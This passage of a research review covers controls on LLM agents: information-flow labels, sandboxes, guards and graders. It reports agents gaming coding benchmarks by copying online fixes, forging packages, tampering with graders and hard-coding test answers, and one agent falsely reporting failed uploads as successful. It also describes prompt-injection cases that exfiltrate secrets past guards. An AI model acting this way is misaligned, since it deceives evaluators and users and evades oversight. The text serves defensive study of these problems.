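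The security benefit is harder to judge. Only 0.3% of attacks succeeded with the label checks off and 0.2% with them on, and two of the successes with the checks on came from runs in which SPA had already rejected the plan. Even when later planners could read the stored values, only 0.6% succeeded. The benchmark's attacks mostly targeted tool outputs and rarely used stored data. The experiment therefore measured the labels' drawbacks well, but hardly tested the labels against the delayed attacks they are meant to stop.

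### Separate boundaries in one pipeline

QuantHarness uses three boundaries because a trading strategy passes through several stages, including specification, data selection, coding, testing and review. The information boundary, a form of input control, selects the information each stage receives. The action and commitment boundaries are forms of artifact control. The action boundary limits the tools a stage may call, and the commitment boundary determines whether later stages may rely on a stage's output.

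Mao and colleagues tested each boundary on 30 tasks by switching it off without changing the settings of the others. In the test of the information boundary, the project history contained accepted, outdated and rejected decisions, and the boundary passed only the accepted version to the model. When the boundary was off, the model had to work out which version was current, and its code used invalid information in 11 of the 30 tasks.

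In the test of the action boundary, the model could build a dataset before its plan was approved or wait briefly for approval. It chose to build early in 22 tasks. The boundary blocked all 22 requests. Without the boundary, all 22 requests created files.

To test the commitment boundary, the researchers added a comment to the strategy code in 14 of the 30 tasks after a reviewing model had approved it. The comment didn't change how the program ran, but the code was no longer the version that the reviewer had approved. The system refused to finalize any of the 14 altered versions with the boundary on, and finalized all of them with it off. It accepted the 16 unaltered versions either way.

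These tests show that a failure at one boundary can get past the rest of the system. The zero counts are less informative because they mostly confirm that each check works as designed. The model took the wrong option when it could 11 times out of 30 in the first test and 22 in the second, which is better evidence that the checks are needed. The information test involved outdated decisions, not secrets, so it doesn't establish noninterference.

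In ordinary runs, the model's first version of the strategy succeeded in 25 tasks with the information boundary and 23 without it, a difference too small to mean much. All 30 runs finished correctly with the action boundary, compared with 23 when the model had more tools, less guidance and fewer checks. None of these runs involved unauthorized behavior, so the benefit came from keeping the model on task.

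### Fragments that are harmless on their own

Labels can also fail when several agents each hold part of a secret. Suppose one agent reports "12", another reports "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A check that looks for the complete code finds nothing in either message. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, write this as

R({aᵢ}) = ⊥ for every i, while R(M) = z

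R is software that tries to identify a protected object z, aᵢ is a single artifact, M is the set of all artifacts, and ⊥ means R found no protected object.

The researchers' main experiment split each protected object across messages, stored notes and handoffs between agents. They confirmed that no single artifact revealed the object but that all of them together did. A model then proposed to send the complete object somewhere, and a gate, which is ordinary software, applied a fixed policy to decide whether to carry out the proposal. The gate relied on a check of each artifact separately under local control, and on a check of all the artifacts together under global control. The proposals, artifacts and policy were the same in both conditions.

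When the policy forbade the action, local control let 413 of 480 proposals through and global control let none through. When the policy required the action, 459 of 480 went through under both. A gate that blocked everything would also have a perfect security score, so the researchers score a pair of cases as correct only if the system blocks the forbidden use and completes the authorized one.

The 86% failure rate for local control doesn't estimate how often such leaks happen in practice. The researchers constructed the fragments so that local checks would miss them. They also let proposals through when the check couldn't identify a protected object. Blocking those proposals would have stopped the leaks under local control, but it would also have stopped the authorized work. In a more natural test, models wrote the messages themselves, and the final model reassembled a forbidden object in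 three of 60 cases. Global control blocked all three. However, the system delivered the authorized object in only 15 of 60 cases, largely because models failed to assemble the pieces.

Global control also has a weakness. When 15 agents each held part of a record, the software failed to recognize the record in 19 of 168 cases, and all 19 forbidden actions went ahead. Every field was available, but the software had no reliable link between the fragments and the record they came from. When only four of the 15 agents held parts of the record, the software recognized it every time, so the failures came from dividing the record into more pieces rather than from having more agents.

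Zhang and colleagues then asked models to maintain these links as they passed work along. When the instructions defined each field precisely, the models kept a complete record of origins in 834 of 840 cases, compared with 202 when the instructions gave only the data types. But in 676 cases with precise definitions, at least one model still misreported what an outside message had claimed about permission or how much authority the message had. When ordinary software recorded the origins instead, the record was complete in all 480 test cases. This supports keeping labels outside the model, as SPA does.

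A label also has to identify the particular object, not just its type. In another test, each task contained two similar values, one the agent had to report and one it had to withhold. A reviewer that looked only for sensitive types of content withheld the forbidden value about 88% of the time but never got both decisions right. Telling the reviewer which value had which permission raised the share of fully correct tasks to about 97%. Having software delete the forbidden value before release raised it to more than 99%.

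### Whether scientific agents need deterministic boundaries

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that agents can't be trusted with high-stakes scientific work unless software outside the model controls their actions and data flows. By "deterministic" they mean that this software applies fixed rules instead of relying on a model's judgment. Their argument concerns agents that read untrusted text, can access private data and can act on the outside world.

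They start from the claim that training alone can't guarantee that a model will separate commands from data. A model receives the user's instructions and a downloaded paper as one sequence of tokens. They argue that if the system identifies commands by content alone, some attacker's text will pass as a command. Their proof is only a sketch, and it nearly assumes its conclusion by treating every content-based rule as forgeable.

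A simpler argument supports part of the claim. Any rule based only on text that accepts a genuine command must also accept an exact copy of it. But an attacker usually controls only part of the sequence, so an application can prevent exact copies by reserving certain markers for trusted instructions and stripping them from outside text. This doesn't provide a guarantee, because the model may still follow instructions that lack the markers. The theorem establishes only that some attack has a non-zero chance of success, which could be too small to matter.

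Whether deterministic boundaries are necessary therefore depends on how much risk is acceptable. If a system must never carry out a forbidden action, whatever text it reads, a defense that usually works is not enough. Bhattarai and Vu argue that a 5% success rate for attacks is not reassuring when a single success can expose credentials. Their argument is convincing for agents with access to credentials or laboratory equipment, but a screen that misses about 1% of attacks may be good enough for an agent that orders food.

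They also claim that their architecture, Trinity, is enough to prevent unauthorized actions. A planner reads outside documents and proposes actions from a fixed list. A gate checks each proposal against the user's permissions and the labels on the data, and a separate worker carries out the actions the gate allows. If the gate is correct and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action.

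That guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of the gate, so most of the difficulty is in writing the policy and assigning the labels. In one of their examples, a PDF contains a hidden instruction for the agent to email a private key to an attacker. The gate blocks the email because its body comes from a confidential file. This works only if the file's label carries over to the body of the email, even if a model rewrote the text on the way.

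Bhattarai and Vu's argument about science rests on the further premise that people must be able to identify the sources of any claim an agent makes, reconstruct the reasoning behind it and rule out unauthorized influence. They call Trinity the minimal architecture that meets these requirements, but don't prove that a simpler one would fail. They also accept that untrusted documents may influence the planner's reasoning. A planted paper could therefore distort the conclusion of a literature review without causing any forbidden action. Labels on documents also can't show whether a conclusion came from the documents or from the model's training. The argument for controlling actions is much stronger than the argument that these controls make scientific conclusions trustworthy.

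Bhattarai and Vu report no experiments, but they propose three targets for Trinity. It should allow no forbidden actions, wrongly block less than 5% of ordinary work and reduce task completion by less than 10%. SPA's much larger loss in task completion shows that strict integrity checks can fall far short of the 10% target.

### When another control opens another route

A pipeline with both kinds of control can be less secure than it would be with only one. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied a coding agent that has to upload a status report to an approved service. A guard checks each action the model proposes, including the destination of any upload. A sandbox blocks network access and protects certain files. Because the sandbox also blocks legitimate uploads, a mediator program outside it sends the requests the guard has approved.

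In the attack, text in the repository tells the agent to include a secret from a configuration file in the upload. The agent is allowed to read that file and the upload goes to the approved destination, so the guard approves the request and the mediator delivers the secret.

The researchers ran a small pilot and then a larger set of tasks, repeating each task twice:

| Controls | Harmful attack runs (pilot) | Harmful attack runs (larger set) | Ordinary runs completed (pilot) | Ordinary runs completed (larger set) |
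|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for secret lines | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone stopped every attack but also blocked every upload. Adding the guard and the mediator restored the uploads but also let some of the leaks through. The check in the last row refuses any upload that contains a complete line from the configuration file. It worked in the pilot, but in the larger set the agent sent the secret value without the variable name in front of it, so no complete line matched. In a separate set of tests, encoding the file also got past the check.

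A follow-up used SafeAgents, a guard that combines a scanner with a judging model, and OpenShell, a sandbox. OpenShell alone had no harmful outcomes in 12 attack runs, and the two together had none in nine valid runs. SafeAgents added no measurable protection because OpenShell alone had no harmful outcomes to prevent. With the mediator added, two of seven valid runs leaked the complete configuration file in encoded form. Twelve of the follow-up's 80 runs had no valid score because the judging model ran out of space for its answer.

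These results are consistent with the derivation, because the system left both routes open. The policy allowed the secret into the model's context, and the mediator let the model's request out of the sandbox. The results are evidence against judging a system by how many controls it has. Each experiment used a single local model and a few hand-written attacks, so the rates are weak evidence about other agents, but even one delivered secret shows that approving a destination doesn't make what is sent there safe.

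Singh and Srinivasa also tried approving the contents. Their first version accepted only four exact messages. It blocked both attack runs, but also both ordinary uploads, because the agent had typed a backslash and the letter n where the rule required a line break. After each of these four refusals, the agent reported that the upload had succeeded. A second version allowed for differences in formatting, decoded the message and compared it with the approved public text. It blocked both attacks and delivered both ordinary uploads. This comparison requires knowing the approved text in advance, so a mediator can't use it for a report that the agent has yet to write.

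## Whether one control is enough in coding tests

Researchers can use coding benchmarks to measure how much each route contributes to an agent's result. The correct answer to every task already exists, so they can hide it from the agent, from the grader's environment, or from both, and compare the scores. So far, researchers have tested input control more thoroughly than artifact control.

### The parts of a coding test

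Many coding benchmarks start from a bug that programmers have already fixed in a public software project. The agent gets a description of the problem and the project's repository as it stood before the fix, including the files and their change history. The agent edits the code, and the benchmark collects the edits as a patch. The grader then adds hidden tests to the project and runs them. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others already passed and should still pass.

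*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. The benchmark revises SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of 731 tasks from 11 projects.

The secrets in a coding test are the hidden tests and the reference patch, which is the fix the project's own programmers wrote. Either can reach the result through the model's context or the grader's environment. Grading also has an integrity problem, because an agent that can change the grader's environment may pass without a working patch.

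### Fixes found online and in the history

Reward hacking is when an agent gets a high score without doing the intended work. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool and trains its own model, Composer, measured one form of it in 2026. Jain describes the results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum reasoning setting, on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw everything the coding agent did but not whether the run passed. In 57% of the runs, the coding agent found the finished fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository's history, which still contained later changes. Of the runs that passed, the agent had retrieved the fix in 63%.

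Cursor then closed both sources. It replaced the history with a single entry before the agent started, and blocked the network except for a proxy that let the agent install packages from approved registries. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

From these figures, Opus 4.8 seems to have often looked up fixes it could have produced without help. If 63% of passing runs retrieved the fix, about 55% of all runs both retrieved it and passed. Closing the sources lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could still pass roughly three-quarters of the tasks for which it had retrieved an answer. Dan and colleagues found something similar with a frontier model that passed 351 tasks by copying reference solutions from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them.

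Closing the sources can also change how models compare. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.4 both scored about 79% with the sources open. With them closed, Composer 2.5 scored 71.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.2%.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons, and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as the company's own. But the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro was in Cursor's own model, which makes the result more credible. Jain doesn't give an error rate for the auditor. He notes that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, since telling a model to work without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

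Cursor blocked access to the web and the history together, so the scores don't show how much each restriction contributed. It also restored the original history for scoring so that the tests would run as usual. A patch could therefore have read a fix during the tests that the agent couldn't see while writing the patch. Jain reports no patch that did this, but the experiment tested input control without full control over what submitted patches could read.

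### Why agents keep looking

Blocking the obvious sources of answers doesn't stop agents from looking for them. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested still searched for the answer in a sealed environment, mostly on the hardest tasks.

This matters more in training, where a successful search earns a reward and the model learns to repeat it. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, points out that better isolation can correct an inflated benchmark score, but a model that has learned to retrieve answers needs retraining. It also warns against relying on proxy settings that the model can change; the network itself has to block the connection.

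Alibaba's Qwen Team removed later changes from repository histories and turned off the network for tasks that didn't need it. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team reports that these steps were not enough on their own. Agents searched the history in 21.1% of training runs, and those runs passed slightly less often than average (56.6% versus 60.0%), which suggests that removing the later changes worked. But in 4.3% of runs the agent retrieved parts of a solution from elsewhere, and 72.3% of those runs passed.

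The team then added a model that filtered out unreliable tasks and a monitor that reviewed the agent's behavior. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents passed by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they passed honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The monitor checks what the agent did after the fact, whereas information-flow control limits what can reach the agent.

### When the grader shares the agent's container

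The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its hidden tests in the same container the agent had worked in. The grader restored the test files but not the other software it relied on. To demonstrate the weakness, Dan and colleagues wrote a scripted agent that left the project's code alone and altered one of the programs the grader used. The agent received full marks, and inspecting its patch would not have revealed the tampering.

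Sharing a container can also harm an agent that does honest work. In 44 runs, the agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change, so the grader couldn't install the tests. In another 13, the agent had rebuilt a component with a different version of some software than the grader used, and the grader crashed.

Dan and colleagues now extract the agent's edits as a patch and test that patch in a new container, much as FrontierMath Erdős does with proofs. This discards anything the agent changed outside the patch. While the agent works, it can connect only to the model's provider, and the repository's history doesn't contain the fix.

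With the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 of those runs downloaded the task's own project. Closing the network prevented this, but some agents that could no longer download a software package made a fake one outside the patch. Gemini did this in three tasks, and Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling did it too. All of these submissions passed in the agent's container and failed in the clean container.

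These forgeries are the most direct evidence that a coding benchmark needs both controls. Agents made them because input control had blocked the download, and with input control alone, all of them would have counted as passes. However, the runs of 11 systems on 642 tasks produced only a handful of forgeries, whereas a single model had copied solutions on 351 tasks of the earlier version. For the models tested, the open network distorted scores much more than the shared container did.

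A clean container removes what the agent left behind, but it doesn't limit what the patch can read. Dan and colleagues reopen the network for grading because 32 tasks need downloads at that stage, so a patch might fetch something while the tests run. They inspect patches separately for imitation packages. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) explains that a correct patch can fail if the network is closed during grading, because an offline grader may hold only the packages that the reference patch needs, and the correct patch may need a different version.

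Benchmarks other than SWE-Bench Pro also have this problem. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of ten agent benchmarks that found 219 flaws, including agents and graders sharing an environment.

### A shared grader as a training reward

Even if forged results are rare in ordinary runs, they may become common if training rewards them. To study this, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) compared two graders in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. The shared grader puts the submitted files in the same directory as the tests and runs them together, so a submission can interfere with how the run ends, how the grader compares values or how it reports results. The isolated grader loads the solution in a separate process, gives it the same inputs and compares its outputs as plain text.

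The researchers trained four open-weight models on 1,461 programming problems and rewarded them for passing the shared grader. They used the isolated grader only to audit the results. A submission s counted as a confirmed hack when

s contains a known method of interference, shared(s) = pass, and isolated(s) = fail.

In one version of the experiment, the models had previously trained on documents about the test software, and the instructions didn't mention hacking. The pass rate on the shared grader rose above the rate on the isolated one for all four models. In another version, the instructions described hacking methods, and pass rates rose on the shared grader but stayed near zero on the isolated one. Instructions that prohibited these methods delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it.

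The Qwen models still passed some problems on the isolated grader, mainly by writing the expected answers to test cases into their code. Isolation can't stop this, just as sealing the environment couldn't stop the program that printed 4172.

Hu and colleagues also showed other models examples of code that had passed the shared grader. With ten examples from a trained Qwen model, 84.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were confirmed hacks, compared with 0.4% of GPT-5.5's. The shared grader had let hacks into the examples, whereas the isolated grader would have rejected every confirmed hack before another model saw it.

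Some developers already use both controls in training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading each patch in a separate environment and removing later changes and leftover solution files from the repositories. A judging model then checks the submissions that pass, and any it identifies as hacks receive no reward.

### Testing one defense at a time

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two controls comes from Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. The benchmark gives agents multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, all without network access. In the ordinary version, a grading script and files related to the task sit near the agent's inputs. Thaman switched on four defenses, first one at a time and then together, and averaged the results over 13 models:

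| Defense | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Randomized intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Hardened grading boundaries | 3.8% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Reduced file access is an input control. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions hadn't mentioned and copied the answers instead of searching the log. When the file was absent, it solved the task honestly. Hardened grading boundaries control submitted artifacts by keeping the grader outside the agent's sandbox, protecting the grader's files and rejecting submissions in the wrong format.

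Each control left more than half of the exploits in place when used alone. Thaman didn't test these two together without the other defenses, but the figures give a range for the missing result. If the controls stop entirely different exploits, the rate with both would be

6.5 − (6.5 − 4.1) − (6.5 − 3.8) = 1.4%.

If reduced file access stopped only exploits that hardened boundaries also stop, the rate would stay at 3.8%. Both figures hold only if neither control leads agents to try something new, and the forged packages in SWE-Bench Pro V2 suggest that a control can do so.

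All four defenses together barely changed task success, from 83.2% without them to 82.8% with them. An exploit in this benchmark is not always a false pass, since the o3 run counted as an exploit although its answer was correct. The models are also old, and their exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so the averages are a poor guide to any one agent.

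### Answers remembered from training

Neither control removes what a model learned in training. Models are often trained on public projects and their fixes, and a model that remembers a fix doesn't have to look for it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one reason for abandoning the benchmark. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

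*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested recall more systematically. Each model received a task's identifier and small parts of its description, but no code. Every model showed clear evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled details of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

A model might guess the right file, so a comparison with other projects is useful. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) asked two earlier Claude models to name the files that needed changes from the problem description alone. The models named all the files for 65% and 63% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but for only 12% of those in a comparison set from other popular projects. Guessing alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

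Recall also varies between models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked agents to build whole programs from a specification and measured what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also occurred in the original project. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, while eight other models never did.

The effect of memory on scores is less clear. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared pass rates for the 10% of solutions most similar to the reference patches and the 10% least similar. For each of ten models, the difference was between −1.4 and 2.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. *SWE Atlas* (2026) likewise found that passing solutions to its own tasks were not copies of the reference patch. These comparisons are based on wording, however, so they could miss cases where a model remembered the idea behind a fix but wrote it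 differently.

Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 with both controls in place, but the public fixes are older than the models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup prevents retrieval during the test but not memorization before it. The score therefore doesn't show how many solutions Opus 5 remembered rather than worked out. Using tasks from private projects, or from after a model's training data ends, avoids most of the problem.

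### Patches fitted to the tests

A patch can also pass because the hidden tests cover too little. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such patches in 100 of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. For each task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to write a patch that would pass the tests without solving the task, once with only the information an agent would have and once after seeing the tests.

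When a patch passed, Rajan looked for an extra test that the reference patch passed and that patch failed. This confirmed a wrong patch in 23 of the 100 tasks. One program was supposed to rewrite search queries in general but contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to reject unsafe command-line options but rejected only the two in the tests. In another 35 tasks, a patch passed but the checks couldn't determine whether it was correct.

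A clean grading container doesn't help here, because the table of queries is part of the patch. Hiding the tests makes these patches harder to write, but a model can sometimes guess what the tests will check. The 23 tasks include successes with the tests visible and with them hidden, so they don't show how much hiding the tests helps. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the attacks succeeded in 2 of 62 tasks, and only after the attacker had read the grading code.

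The result shows what can pass the tests when a model is trying to beat them, not how often ordinary agents submit wrong patches. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan found successful attacks on 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. Among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on the same benchmark, the review confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Models alone judged which patches were wrong, and the counts include only cases the checks could confirm.

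The remedy is better tests. For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan produced a test that the reference patch passes and the wrong patch fails. Dan and colleagues had already repaired or discarded 480 of the original 731 tasks for various faults. Some of these faults caused correct patches to fail, which limiting information would not have fixed.

### How sudo L7 combines the controls

The harness of a coding benchmark is the software that runs the agent and its grader. The harness in *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) uses both controls but no clean grading container. The benchmark has 60 tasks with deliberately incomplete requests, such as "make this faster". The grader is another agent, running GPT-6 Sol, which reads the first agent's transcript, inspects and runs its code, and judges the work against a hidden list of criteria. Results from ordinary tests are only part of the evidence.

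On the input side, the agent can reach only its model's provider. It has no web search and no project history other than the starting state. The harness copies the grading criteria into the container only after the agent finishes.

The grader then works in the same container, so the harness has to account for anything the agent left there. It stops any programs still running, since they could read the criteria or interfere with grading. It records the agent's changes without relying on the repository's own settings, which the agent could have altered to hide an edit. It checks that the grader's software is unmodified, takes the grade directly from the grader's output instead of from a file, and flags signs of tampering for each attempt.

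The grader is also a language model, so text the agent wrote could act as a prompt injection and cause it to award a higher mark. The grader ignores instruction files left in the workspace, and the harness marks test output so that the grader can tell it apart from its instructions. The agent's artifact is the grader's input, so a safeguard here is part of both the input control and the artifact control.

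Heiner and colleagues don't report how often agents triggered the tampering flags, or what happened to scores with the safeguards off. The benchmark is a useful example of how to combine the controls, but it isn't evidence that the combination works better than either one alone. A fresh container would make several of these checks unnecessary, but the grader would still have to read text the agent wrote.

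### An experiment that would separate the effects

To measure what each control contributes, researchers would have to run the same tasks with each control on and off. Write S for the share of tasks that an agent passes:

| | Artifact control off | Artifact control on |
|---|---|---|
| Input control off | S₀₀ | S₀₁ |
| Input control on | S₁₀ | S₁₁ |

Input control stops the agent from reaching the fix through the web or the history. With artifact control, the grader runs the patch in a fresh container that also has no access to the fix. The difference S₁₀ − S₁₁ is the share of passes that artifact control removes once input control is in place, and S₀₁ − S₁₁ is the share that input control removes once artifact control is in place. If either difference is close to zero, the control already in place is enough for those models and tasks.

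Cursor's study comes close to comparing S₀₀ with S₁₀, and Dan and colleagues' study comes close to comparing S₁₀ with S₁₁. But the two studies used different models and versions of the tasks, and neither fully restricted what a patch could read during grading. Thaman's experiment has results for each control alone but not for both together.

The experiment needs only two sets of agent runs. After each run, researchers can grade the same patch twice, once in the agent's container and once in the clean one, as Dan and colleagues did with the network closed. Chance differences between runs then don't affect the measurement of artifact control. Input control changes what the agent does, so it needs separate runs, preferably several for each task. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) shows one way to pair these runs. Its two versions of an agent started from separate copies of the same prepared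 project, and the harness made the hidden tests available only for scoring. For one of its benchmarks, an automatic check prevented the model from starting if the container still had a way to reach the network.

A control may lower the score by stopping a hack or by blocking a necessary download, so someone would have to examine the patches whose verdict changed. The patches that pass in all four conditions also need extra tests, to find any that fit only the original tests. Using new or private tasks would minimize remembered answers.

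The comparison would have to be repeated for training, with a separate model trained under each of the four conditions. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the models learned to exploit the shared grader because doing so earned them reward. Results from models that had never trained against a grader would therefore understate how much isolating it matters. Feedback after each attempt would also have to stay the same across conditions, because verdicts give the model information.

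## Whether an artifact can be approved before it runs

A Lean checker approves a proof once, and the proof needs no monitoring afterwards. Flowsh lets a shell command start and then checks each network request it makes. Researchers disagree about which approach suits the programs, plans and instructions that agents use. A check before the run can stop a bad artifact before it does any harm and can cover every path the artifact might take, while a check during the run can use the actual values and recipient. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that verification in advance can cover every possible run of a fixed workflow, but not a plan that the model has yet to write. A monitor can handle new plans, but it has to approve each action without information about which actions will follow. None of the studies in the survey managed both for open-ended plans.

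### Two mail skills with the same code

A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, often with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safe version and a leaking version of a skill for sending email. Both versions have the same code, which always calls `send_email(body)`, but they give the model different instructions for writing the body. The safe version's instructions contain a fixed template, while the leaking version's tell the model to copy a password from its context into the message.

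A reviewer could correctly prove that the code never reads a password in either version. The model reads the password, and the code only sends the text it receives. In this simple case, a reviewer who also read the instructions would probably notice the difference. But an attacker may be able to reword the leaking version so that the reviewer finds nothing new in it while the model still copies the password.

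Li and colleagues prove a theorem about a gate that examines a skill in advance. The gate decides whether calls through one exit, such as the mail tool, still need checks at run time. Let O be everything that leaves through that exit. The gate is sound if, for every skill it reviews, every context and any two values s₁ and s₂ of the secret,

d(O given s₁, O given s₂) ≤ δ

Here d is the largest difference in the probability of any event, and δ is a small permitted leak. When δ is zero, this is noninterference for a single exit. The theorem has two conditions:

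1. The gate has the same evidence about a safe version of the skill and a leaking version.
2. An attacker can arrange a context in which the leaking version exceeds δ if nothing checks its calls.

If both hold, a sound gate must keep the run-time checks for both versions.

To see why, write E(K) for the gate's evidence about skill K, and g for its decision. Let K₀ be the safe version and K₁ the leaking one. Equal evidence forces equal decisions:

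if E(K₀) = E(K₁), then g(E(K₀)) = g(E(K₁))

If the gate drops the checks for K₀, it must also drop them for K₁. By the second condition, K₁ leaks more than δ in some context, so the gate isn't sound. A sound gate must therefore keep the checks for K₀, even though K₀ is harmless.

The proof is short, and most of the dispute is about the first condition. If the evidence covers only the code, it is the same for both versions because they share the same code. The condition then requires only that the model behaves safely with one set of instructions. If the evidence also covers the instructions, the condition holds when a rewrite of them changes what the model does without changing what the reviewer finds. Li and colleagues don't show that such a rewrite exists for every reviewer.

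### Evidence that tells the versions apart

The theorem doesn't apply when evidence distinguishes the safe version from the leaking one. Some scanners search the whole package for such evidence. The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* (2026) combines 41 pattern rules, a model's review of the instructions, labels on the values that reach sensitive operations, and checks on where the skill installs software from.

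Other researchers run the skill in a sandbox before anyone approves it. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes tests aimed at each skill's likely risks, because a workflow that looks harmless when read may become harmful in a particular setting. *SkillSentry* (2026) compares the same task with and without the skill, under matching starting conditions. It reports a violation only if the skill caused a completed action beyond what its description advertised. This could expose the leaking mail skill only if one of the tests put a password in the context. A finite set of tests can't rule out a leak in some other context.

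Li and colleagues also prove a positive result for code. Let v be the inputs that the code receives, and F the function that turns them, and possibly a secret s, into what leaves through the exit. The run-time check at that exit is unnecessary for confidentiality if

F(v, s₁) = F(v, s₂) for every v, and
Pr[v | s₁] = Pr[v | s₂].

The first line requires that the code not use the secret, even to determine whether to make the call. The second requires that the choice of inputs not depend on the secret either. In the derivation for a single stage, artifact control supplies the first condition and input control supplies the second. A proof about the code can establish only the first. In the mail skill, for example, v is the message body, which the model writes from a context that contains the password.

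A program that calls no model when it runs can be judged more fully than a text that a model must interpret, because its behavior follows from its code, inputs and environment, so a checker can reason about every path. Dahl's frozen database procedure is one example. The effect of a skill's instructions also depends on the model, the rest of the context and chance. For programs that call a model partway through, language-based agent control checks each new program before it starts.

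### A plan proved before any tool runs

No checker can decide every question about every program, so systems that approve programs before they run often restrict the language those programs can be written in. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its plan as a set of steps with explicit conditions for moving between them. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the domain's rules.

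In one example, an airline allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. The agent's plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if fewer than 24 hours have passed, but never checks for flights already taken. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent contacts the airline's systems, and the agent has to repair it. Rules can also cover where data comes from. For example, a rule can require that a refund amount derive from the reservation record.

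Soteria still needs a run-time monitor because a language model carries out the plan and may depart from it. On 50 airline tasks, proving the plans in advance reduced rule violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. The full system, which added the monitor and a library of proven procedures, had no violations. That is unsurprising, since the monitor blocks any action that breaks the rules the researchers used for scoring. The small effect of the proofs alone is more informative, because it shows that a proof about a plan doesn't guarantee much when the model can depart from the plan.

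The plan was still useful with the monitor in place because, when the monitor blocked an action, the agent could look up the remaining permitted steps instead of improvising. Adding the monitor to the other components raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the steps in the plan, which would bring the executed actions much closer to what Dafny proved.

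### How PACE checks each call

Li and colleagues built PACE to decide whether to allow each tool call immediately before it runs. At that point, PACE has the exact arguments, the user's request and a record of what the agent has read, and it can still stop the call.

The first check looks for paths of influence. PACE keeps a graph that connects pieces of data to the operations that used or produced them. When the agent proposes a call, PACE adds a link from each argument to the operation and another from the operation to its effect. If the effect is unsafe and a path leads to it from protected or untrusted data, PACE looks for the set of links to cut with the lowest total weight. It can't undo earlier calls, so it can cut only the current call's links, either by blocking the call or by neutralizing every argument that carries such data. PACE usually blocks the call, because removing an argument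 doesn't help if the same data led the model to make the call.

The second check compares the call's effects with what the user asked for. PACE turns the user's request into capabilities that limit the operations, targets and budget. Text from the model can't add capabilities. The call must meet nine conditions, including that the request covers the effect and that the permission hasn't expired.

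In the leaking mail skill, the password is protected data and the message body is an argument. PACE can detect the password in the body even if the model encoded it in a common format such as base64. It would miss a password that the model paraphrased or split into short fragments.

PACE has two configurations, and the researchers tested only the weaker one. In the certified configuration, the action that finally runs must keep the paths cut and pass the second check again after any change. This still falls short of noninterference because it covers only the paths that the graph represents. If the second check approves a call that the first check blocked, the tested configuration can restore the call, reopening every path that the block had closed. It can also apply a predefined repair without rechecking the result, and it releases some low-impact calls that fail the second check.

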